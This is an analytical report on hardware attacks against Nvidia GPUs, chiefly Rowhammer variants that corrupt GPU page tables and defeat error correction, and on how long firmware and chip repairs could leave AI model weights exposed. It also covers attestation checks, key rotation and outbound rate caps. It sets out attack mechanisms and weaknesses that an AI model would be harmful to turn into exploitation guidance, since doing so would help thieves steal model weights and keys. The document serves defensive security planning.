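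*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate Rowhammer bit flips on an Nvidia GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and used them to reduce the accuracy of AI models. In 2026, two more attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the CPU's memory from the GPU. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GDDRHammer works only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is off.

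Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, removed that condition. A GPU keeps its page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, in its own memory. The researchers flipped a bit in one of their program's page table entries so that it pointed to another page table. Their program could then rewrite its own translations and read or change anything in the GPU's memory. They used this to copy the weights of a language model and steal cryptographic keys.

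They then changed data that Nvidia's driver accepted from the GPU without checking it properly. This gave them full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the whole attack takes under 20 seconds.

GPUBreach combines a flaw in the driver with a flaw in the memory cells. Nvidia can repair the driver by making it check everything it receives from the GPU before using it. An update might also protect the page tables by having the driver keep them in a separate part of memory, away from rows that ordinary programs can open. Bits in the memory cells would still flip, and could corrupt other data.

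### How error correction lost its guarantee

Nvidia recommends error correction against Rowhammer. The RTX A6000 supports it, but turning it on can slow the card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. Lin and colleagues assumed error correction was off, which was the default at two cloud companies they checked.

The card is thought to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit flips, the check byte shows which one, and the card corrects it. If two flip, the card detects the error but cannot correct it. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, and the card then changes a bit that was right and continues with wrong data.

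This was enough against the early attacks, which caused so few flips that two rarely fell in the same 16 bytes. GPUHammer produced 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) opened the target rows more often than the decoys and produced 114,488 on the same model and about 377,000 on an RTX A5000. In four memory banks on each of four cards, it found 387 pairs of flips that error correction could only detect and two triples that it could miss.

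The researchers then turned on error correction. The A6000 hit an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. They could still take over the GPU's memory. Triple flips sometimes went undetected, and after detecting a double flip the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data.

Error correction, which slows the card, thus went from a repair to a partial repair in 14 months. New firmware might shorten the 10 milliseconds, but it cannot make the code detect every triple flip. Lin and colleagues recommend memory chips that count how often each row opens, or cryptographic checks on page tables. Both would probably need new hardware.

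Replacing a damaged card would not help either, because a new card of the same model would have the same weakness. The GPU retires a memory row after an uncorrectable error and marks itself as defective after 9 such errors in one bank or 512 in total. An attacker who caused one error an hour would reach 512 in about three weeks.

### Nvidia's notices on Rowhammer

Nvidia issued a security notice on Rowhammer in July 2025. Researchers told Nvidia about GPUBreach on November 11, 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update the notice. The attack became public on April 3, 2026, 143 days after the report. Nvidia learned of GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and asked the researchers to keep the attack secret until August 25, 118 days after the report, when it planned to publish another notice.

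These intervals end with the publication of an attack or a planned notice, so they don't measure how long a patch takes. They show that an owner can wait four months for advice on a flaw in the memory cells, and that the advice may be only to turn on a setting the attack already defeats.

### Are the H100 and B200 vulnerable too?

The results do not apply directly to the H100 and B200, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. *GPUHammer* also tested an A100, which has an earlier form of HBM, and found no flips. The researchers could not tell why. HBM has a different internal structure, and its chips have built-in error correction that can hide single flips. The researchers expected this correction to make attacks on newer GPUs harder but not impossible.

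The A100 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a better access pattern might work on HBM, where the 2025 attempt failed. GPUThor found about 7,000 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer on the same model of card just by using a better pattern. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's notice suggests that GPUs from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

All these attacks also need a program running on the GPU. In confidential mode, one virtual machine has the whole GPU, and the GPU should reject work from a host without the session keys. A hostile operator would therefore have no obvious way to start hammering while the developer's model was running. The danger would come from inside the virtual machine, for example if a developer let customers run their own GPU programs beside the model.

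If someone did take over a confidential GPU this way, the second half of GPUBreach, which exploits the driver's trust in data from the GPU, would matter more than on an ordinary computer. The driver would be inside the confidential virtual machine, so the attack might spread to everything that virtual machine protects.

GPUThor tested four cards, all from the older Ampere generation. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition resembles them more than an H100 does because it has external memory chips, but it encrypts that memory. Depending on the encryption method, a single bit flip might garble a whole block when the GPU decrypts it, which would make a precise change to a page table much harder.

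### Has any GPU flaw needed new silicon?

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in Nvidia's confidential mode, but as far as their experiments show, none has so far needed new chips to fix. Fully repairing Rowhammer probably requires new memory hardware, but the published attacks succeeded on workstation cards that lack the confidential mode.

The closest case is Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic, which needed new circuits in Blackwell to protect it at close to full speed. But Nvidia had announced this limit, so it was a missing protection, like the unprotected registers in AMD's first SEV, and not the failure of a protection Nvidia had promised.

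Only two studies have examined the GPU's trusted execution mode in detail. Both come from the same group and cover one GPU model, with a single GPU per virtual machine. By contrast, several competing groups studied SGX for years.

### Refusing a GPU or a firmware version

The developer's key service relies on Nvidia's attestation to refuse a GPU. Attestation uses a chain of five certificates, for the attestation key, the individual GPU, the provisioning authority that certifies the GPU, the GPU model and Nvidia itself. The verifier gets most of them from the GPU and the driver but uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false root. It then checks with an Nvidia online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

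Nvidia can disable attestation for a single GPU whose identity key has leaked. In principle, it could also disable attestation for every GPU of the same model by revoking that model's certificate. That would be the right response if any operator could extract a GPU's identity key, but it would stop every customer's confidential workloads on those GPUs at once. Revocation also helps only after Nvidia learns that a key has been stolen.

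Old firmware is a different problem, because the GPU and its certificates are still genuine. Nvidia publishes a separate signed file of reference values for each version of the driver and the VBIOS, and the verifier downloads the file for the version named in the GPU's report. A version with a known flaw therefore matches its own file and can pass the check. To block it, Nvidia would have to withdraw the file or revoke the certificate used to sign it, or the developer would have to set a minimum version.

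The two studies by Gu and colleagues do not describe a status like Intel's, which marks machines that are genuine but outdated. They also do not establish whether the GPU prevents an operator from returning to an older signed VBIOS. A developer should therefore keep a list of accepted versions. The verifier should also treat a missing response from Nvidia's service as a refusal, since the operator controls the network and can block the request.

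### A sound GPU beside a broken CPU

All these checks run inside the confidential virtual machine, which depends on the CPU. The virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration, and Gu and colleagues conclude that breaking into it also defeats the GPU's protection. An intruder could then use known GPU attacks that require running code on the same card, such as cache side channels.

An attacker may not even need to break into the developer's virtual machine. TEE.fail showed this by passing Nvidia's attestation with a forged report from the CPU. Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with EPYC 9634 processors, which use AMD's Zen 4 design. Staleus and StackWarp can break that design on servers without the latest updates.

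The CPU and GPU together are therefore only as safe as the one with the worse repair. If Nvidia fixed a driver flaw in a week but the CPU's repair needed a BIOS package that arrived five months later, the weights would remain exposed until then. In a server with an EPYC 7003, whose root secret any operator can extract, no GPU update would end the exposure, so the owner would have to move the GPU to a server with a newer CPU.

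## How far the CPU record predicts repair times for GPUs

Nvidia has published no record of how long it takes to repair flaws in its GPUs' confidential computing mode, so a forecast has to start from Intel and AMD. The argument from CPUs to GPUs has four premises:

1. Some TEE flaws are in parts of a chip that no update can change.
2. The cure for such a flaw waits for a new generation of chips.
3. GPU TEEs also have parts that no update can change.
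4. Owners keep using old hardware for years after the cured chip goes on sale.

If all four are true, some GPU flaws would leave model weights exposed for years. The argument shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

### Permanent parts and Nvidia's earlier boot ROM flaws

Updates can fix most CPU flaws, but not all. They were enough against the four SGX flaws, Plundervolt and the seven attacks on SEV-SNP since 2025. No update could give the first EPYC chips a check against page remapping, or stop an operator from extracting the root secret of an EPYC 7003. If GPUs are similar, Nvidia will be able to fix most published flaws with updates. The exact CPU proportion can't be applied to GPUs, because it depends on which products researchers attacked and how hard they looked.

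Nvidia's GPUs have the same kinds of permanent parts, including a boot ROM that authenticates the first firmware, as Gu and colleagues describe. There seems to be no published flaw in the boot ROM of a data-centre GPU, but Nvidia has made such mistakes in other chips. In 2018, Katherine Temkin disclosed one in Tegra, a family of small Nvidia processors used in devices such as the Nintendo Switch. *TID-220*, from MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes the error as a buffer overflow in the ROM's recovery mode, meaning the code could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. This let an attacker run any program before the chip had locked its protections. According to Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, the flaw compromised the chip's whole root of trust and exposed secrets stored in its fuses.

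The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that Nvidia could make small changes to this ROM in the factory, but nobody could change it afterwards. Nintendo could therefore protect only newly made consoles. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2018) states that the flaw did not affect the company's GPUs, the Tegra X2 or later Tegra chips. The X2 dates from 2016, so a chip without the flaw was available two years before the disclosure, as with several CPU flaws. But according to Red Hot Cyber, a researcher later found a separate boot ROM flaw in the X2's USB recovery mode, and no update can fix that one either.

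The Tegra cases are evidence that Nvidia can ship a boot ROM with a serious, permanent error. They are weak evidence about the H100 or B200, whose boot process differs.

### How soon a corrected chip could arrive

A chip maker can also correct a design within a generation, so a fix doesn't always have to wait for a new one. In 2024, Nvidia changed the Blackwell GPU's mask, the pattern from which the factory prints the circuits, so that more of the finished chips would work. Wong (2024), in *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, relays a report that design flaws had delayed the chips. Quartz's *Nvidia's CEO says a design flaw in its new AI chip* quotes chief executive Jensen Huang calling the flaw "100% Nvidia's fault".

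Three months is probably too optimistic for a security flaw. Nvidia corrected Blackwell before shipping it in volume, and said the fix involved no functional changes. A new access check would change how the chip behaves, so engineers would have to test it against everything else the chip does. According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*, such verification takes up to 70% of the effort in some projects, and every new set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars and adds months. Intel took nine months to sell an SGX chip with a circuit fix for Foreshadow, even with a head start of about half a year.

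Nvidia does not appear to release new generations faster than the CPU makers, which might have given it an advantage in repair times. Its generations from Hopper to Rubin were 23 months apart on average. AMD's five main EPYC generations, from the 7001 in June 2017 to the 9005 in October 2024, were 22 months apart on average.

Nvidia also finishes each design long before customers receive the chip. In August 2025, the company said its Rubin chips were already at the factory, according to *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (Tom's Hardware). They had passed tape-out, when designers send the finished design to be manufactured, a year before the first systems shipped. *Jensen Huang Visits Taiwan as Rubin Trial Production Nears* (TrendForce, 2025) relays a report that Nvidia would complete the final design by March 2026, which would have left some time for small corrections after tape-out,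 but probably not for a new security feature. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, states that chip makers must design security features into the silicon before tape-out.

The wait therefore depends heavily on when someone reports the flaw. Suppose generations are 23 months apart and Nvidia closes each design to functional changes 12 months before shipment. A flaw reported 12 months after a GPU first ships would come a month too late to be fixed in the next generation, so the first corrected generation would ship 34 months after the report. If the flaw were reported 6 months after the GPU first ships, and Nvidia could design and test the fix in the 5 months left, the wait would be 17 months.

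Better design tools may shorten repair times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* describes one such gain, but quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, as saying that verification still takes longest. An unconfirmed account by Live in the Future claims that OpenAI went from a blank design for its first chip to engineering samples in nine months. Even if that is right, it would take more time to manufacture thousands of replacement chips and install them in servers.

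### How long GPUs stay in service

The best evidence on service life comes from cloud companies that have withdrawn old GPUs. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* cites the retirement dates Microsoft announced for its Azure cloud. Microsoft planned to retire servers with K80, P100 and P40 GPUs in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those GPUs launched, and V100 servers in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. The H100 first shipped in October 2022, so on the same schedule the last ones would leave service between late 2029 and late 2031. Individual machines may have shorter lives, because cloud companies also buy a GPU in the years after its launch.

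Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) doubts that old AI chips stay valuable for this long. It notes that H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, which suggests weak demand for older chips. But rents then recovered. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise as AI demand stays* puts the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and closer to $3 later. Even when rents are low, an owner who has already paid for a machine has reason to keep running it as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep.

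Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how Nvidia's total AI computing power divides between generations. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of each year:

| Year | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | Not yet sold |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | Under 1% |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Ampere's share fell from 87% to 21% in two years, while the estimated computing power of all Ampere chips rose by about a tenth. The share fell because Nvidia sold so many Hopper chips, not because owners scrapped the older ones. These are estimates, not counts of machines in use, so the Azure dates are better evidence of how long a GPU lasts.

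The shares are more useful for estimating how much computing power a developer would lose by refusing a flawed generation. A developer whose fleet matched the average would have lost 87% by refusing Ampere at the end of 2022, but only 21% two years later. Epoch finds that older generations usually fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. Refusing a flawed generation is therefore much easier if the flaw is discovered late in that generation's life.

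Since then, Blackwell has largely displaced Hopper in Nvidia's sales. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 alone now accounts for most of the computing power Nvidia sells. A permanent flaw in the B300 would probably cost a developer with many new machines much more than one in the H100. For developers without access to the newest chips, the H100 flaw may be the more expensive one. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips named in research papers, still calls Hopper the installed base.

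Old GPUs are a bigger problem if they still run valuable models, and they may do so for years. theCUBE Research expects owners to move a GPU from training to inference (answering queries), with demanding inference in its third and fourth years and cheaper inference in its fifth and sixth. This is a model of how owners should behave, not a measurement of what they do. If it is right, old GPUs will still hold the weights of current models. Contracts can also keep old GPUs in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years.

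### Pressure from customers and isolated machines

A large customer might be able to speed up a repair. It can probably get test versions of a firmware patch early, or persuade Nvidia to give the patch priority. AI developers want better protection, and OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* lists trusted computing on AI chips first among six security measures. Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, and chip companies took part in the wider group behind it.

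The same customer can do much less about a chip that Nvidia has already designed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers cannot influence a vendor's plans retroactively, and advise them to state their requirements while the vendor is still designing the architecture. They also recommend writing security features into purchase contracts and testing a sample of the chips before accepting a delivery. These steps help with the generation after next. If Nvidia did produce a corrected chip quickly, the customer would still have to compete with other buyers to get enough of them.

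An operator could instead keep a vulnerable GPU in use but isolate it from other customers and outside networks. This works well for a developer that owns its data centre, because most of the attacks described for CPUs require control of the hypervisor, which the developer's own staff control. An outside attacker would first have to break into the host.

Isolation does little for a developer that rents its machines and distrusts the operator, because the operator would do the isolating and could also undo it. The argument from CPUs to GPUs is therefore much stronger for rented machines than for machines the developer owns.

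### Four scenarios

The table applies the two exposure formulas to GPUs. Exposure is counted from the report of the flaw, assuming that the developer keeps weights on the vulnerable machine until the repair or replacement. The firmware flaw has two rows because the developer can install some of the GPU's firmware and the operator installs the rest.

| Scenario | Calculation in months | Exposure |
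|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw, repaired through the driver | Patch 2 to 8, firmware package 0, rollout 0 to 1 | 2 to 9 months |
| Firmware flaw in the VBIOS | Patch 2 to 8, firmware package 0 to 5, rollout 1 to 6 | 3 to 19 months |
| Circuit flaw that firmware cannot switch off | Redesign 9 to 39, retirement 12 to 72 | 21 to 111 months |
| Leaked root secret, if any operator can extract it | The same, unless Nvidia revokes the GPU model's certificate | 21 to 111 months |
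| Attack declared out of scope | No patch and no planned redesign | Until the machine retires, and possibly on its successor |

For a firmware flaw, the patch times come from CPUs. AMD's fastest repair of a recent SEV-SNP flaw took about two months, and Intel's repair of CacheOut took about eight. Nvidia may be faster or slower. A driver repair does not need a server maker's package, and a developer can usually restart its virtual machines within a month. The upper figure of five months for the VBIOS is the delay between AMD's microcode against StackWarp and its platform package for Zen 4 servers. The rollout times are assumptions. If the vendor and the researchers delay publication until the update is in place, the exposure after disclosure can be zero.

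**Circuit flaw.** The shortest redesign time is nine months, which is how long Intel took for Foreshadow. The longest is 39 months. It assumes that the flaw is reported just too late to fix in the next generation, so the developer waits 12 months for that generation and another 27 for the one after. The 27 months is the longest recent gap between Nvidia's generations. Retirement takes a year if the developer gives these machines priority. It takes six years if the operator bought a machine just before the corrected chip appeared and uses it for as long as theCUBE Research expects.

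A middle case combines the 34-month wait calculated earlier with 36 months to replace the last machine, for a total exposure of 70 months. If Nvidia halved that wait to 17 months, the total would still be 53 months. If the developer moved its weights to corrected GPUs within 6 months of their release, the total would fall to 40 months. In this case, the developer gains more from replacing machines quickly than from a faster redesign.

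If someone has stolen the root secret of a single GPU, the exposure lasts until the theft is discovered and Nvidia revokes that GPU's certificate, which may never happen. If any operator can extract the secret with software, Nvidia could stop further releases of weights within days by revoking the certificate for the whole GPU model. But Nvidia might hesitate to cut off every honest customer with that GPU, and AMD took no action over the EPYC 7003. A developer does not need to wait for Nvidia, because its own key service can refuse that GPU model.

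Neither formula gives an end date for an attack **declared out of scope**, because the vendor has not agreed to repair anything. DDRop worked on Intel's servers 66 months after Intel stated the limit that the attack exploits. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for AI chips exclude physical attacks, and ask for tamper protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data. A vendor may still add protection for its own reasons, as Nvidia did for NVLink traffic in Blackwell. Buyers should look for an explicit promise of such protection before assuming that a newer GPU ends the exposure.

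These ranges cover only the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a design in which a remote party checks the attestation of both the CPU's virtual machine and the GPU. If the CPU and GPU both have flaws, the longer repair time applies.

### Copied weights stay copied

All of these repair times are much longer than a thief would need to copy a model's weights. The 397 GB of weights in the Qwen model from Nvidia's speed test would take about 53 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. An attack may extract data more slowly than that, but even the shortest repair time for a firmware flaw would give the thief two months.

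A patch protects only what the machine receives afterwards. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but a developer cannot change a stolen copy of its model, and the thief can go on using that copy even if the developer trains a new one. Changing the decryption key does not help either once the thief has the unencrypted weights.

An operator can also copy encrypted weights from ordinary cloud storage without attacking any chip, then decrypt them months later if a flaw exposes the key. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key does not protect the earlier copy, because the old key still decrypts it.

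How much this matters depends on how long stolen weights keep their value, and there seems to be no published measurement of that. It probably varies with the thief's purpose. Someone who wants to sell access to the model loses most of the benefit once customers can get a better one elsewhere. Someone who wants a dangerous capability, such as help with cyberattacks, can use the model for as long as the targets remain vulnerable to it, even if the original developer releases a newer one.

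Weights that help produce the next model could be most valuable for only a short time. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers that automate AI research to get more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access to it. A thief who copied such a model would also be able to automate AI research, and might build successors before the stolen model became outdated. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) similarly argues that disclosing research methods could erode a technological lead and make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain.

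A hardware flaw that lasts six years is harmful even if each model loses its value after two. The developer would load newer models onto the same machines during those six years, and the flaw would expose each of them.

### What a developer can do before the repair arrives

Confidential computing is one part of a larger plan for protecting weights. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes it as a promising part of a security system for dangerous models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, from level 1, which protects against amateurs, to level 5, which protects against the most capable governments. SecurityWeek reports RAND's view that the necessary measures, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years to deploy. Thiergart and colleagues want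 AI developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. This is one person's estimate, because developers do not publish their level.

Once a patch exists for a firmware flaw, the best protection is for the key service to refuse machines whose CPU firmware, GPU driver or VBIOS is below a minimum version. If the flaw lets an operator forge the attestation report, the key service should refuse the whole processor model.

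Virtual machines that are already running still hold the weights after the developer refuses a new key, so the developer should shut those machines down as soon as it learns of a serious flaw. A hostile operator may already have saved a copy of the machines' encrypted memory or taken the weights.

Developers should rotate keys and use a separate one for each model and, ideally, each hardware generation. A flaw in one generation then exposes only the copies encrypted for it. If a developer uses the same encrypted file and key everywhere, a thief who compromises one server can decrypt a copy taken from any other. Rotation limits the damage from a stolen key but cannot undo it.

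Renting a whole machine protects the developer from other customers who might use a flaw such as Foreshadow or run a Rowhammer program on the same GPU. The company that owns and operates the server can still attack it.

**Controlling physical access** with locked racks and inspections of new hardware makes it harder to attach an interposer or glitch the voltage. Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips to detect tampering and erase sensitive data. That detection has to be built into the chip from the start, so for existing GPUs the developer has to rely on the building's security. The developer still needs a list of accepted machines, in case a thief has extracted an attestation key from a server elsewhere.

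Thiergart and colleagues propose limiting how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights. All of these systems would sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated network within one building (unrelated to an SGX enclave). Hardware at the network's boundary would cap the outgoing data rate, so that stealing a model would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. At 100 kilobits per second, copying the 397 GB model would take about a year.

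The cap would work against both firmware and circuit flaws because it does not rely on the GPU, but it also limits the model's output. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second allows about 3,000 tokens a second for the entire enclave. That may be enough for an internal research team, especially if the developer removes the model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answers out, as the draft suggests. A public service with many users would need a much higher limit, which a thief could also use. The developer also has to control the cap, since a hostile operator could remove it or carry the data out on a disk.

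The surest response to a permanent flaw is to take the weights off the affected hardware. RAND's newer report notes that developers can centralise weights, whereas research knowledge is spread across documents and people. A developer could run its most capable model only on unaffected machines in its own buildings and leave older or less dangerous models on the affected GPUs. The best model would then no longer be exposed to the flaw, and the developer wouldn't have to wait for Nvidia, but it could serve fewer customers with that model. During the first years of a GPU generation, there may be too few other machines to run it on.

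The new machines may also be less protected than the ones the developer left. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's AI chips as well as Nvidia's, and that Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing. A copy of the weights on such a chip has no hardware protection from the operator. Moving a model there from a GPU with a known flaw would make sense only if the developer trusts the new operator more than the old one.
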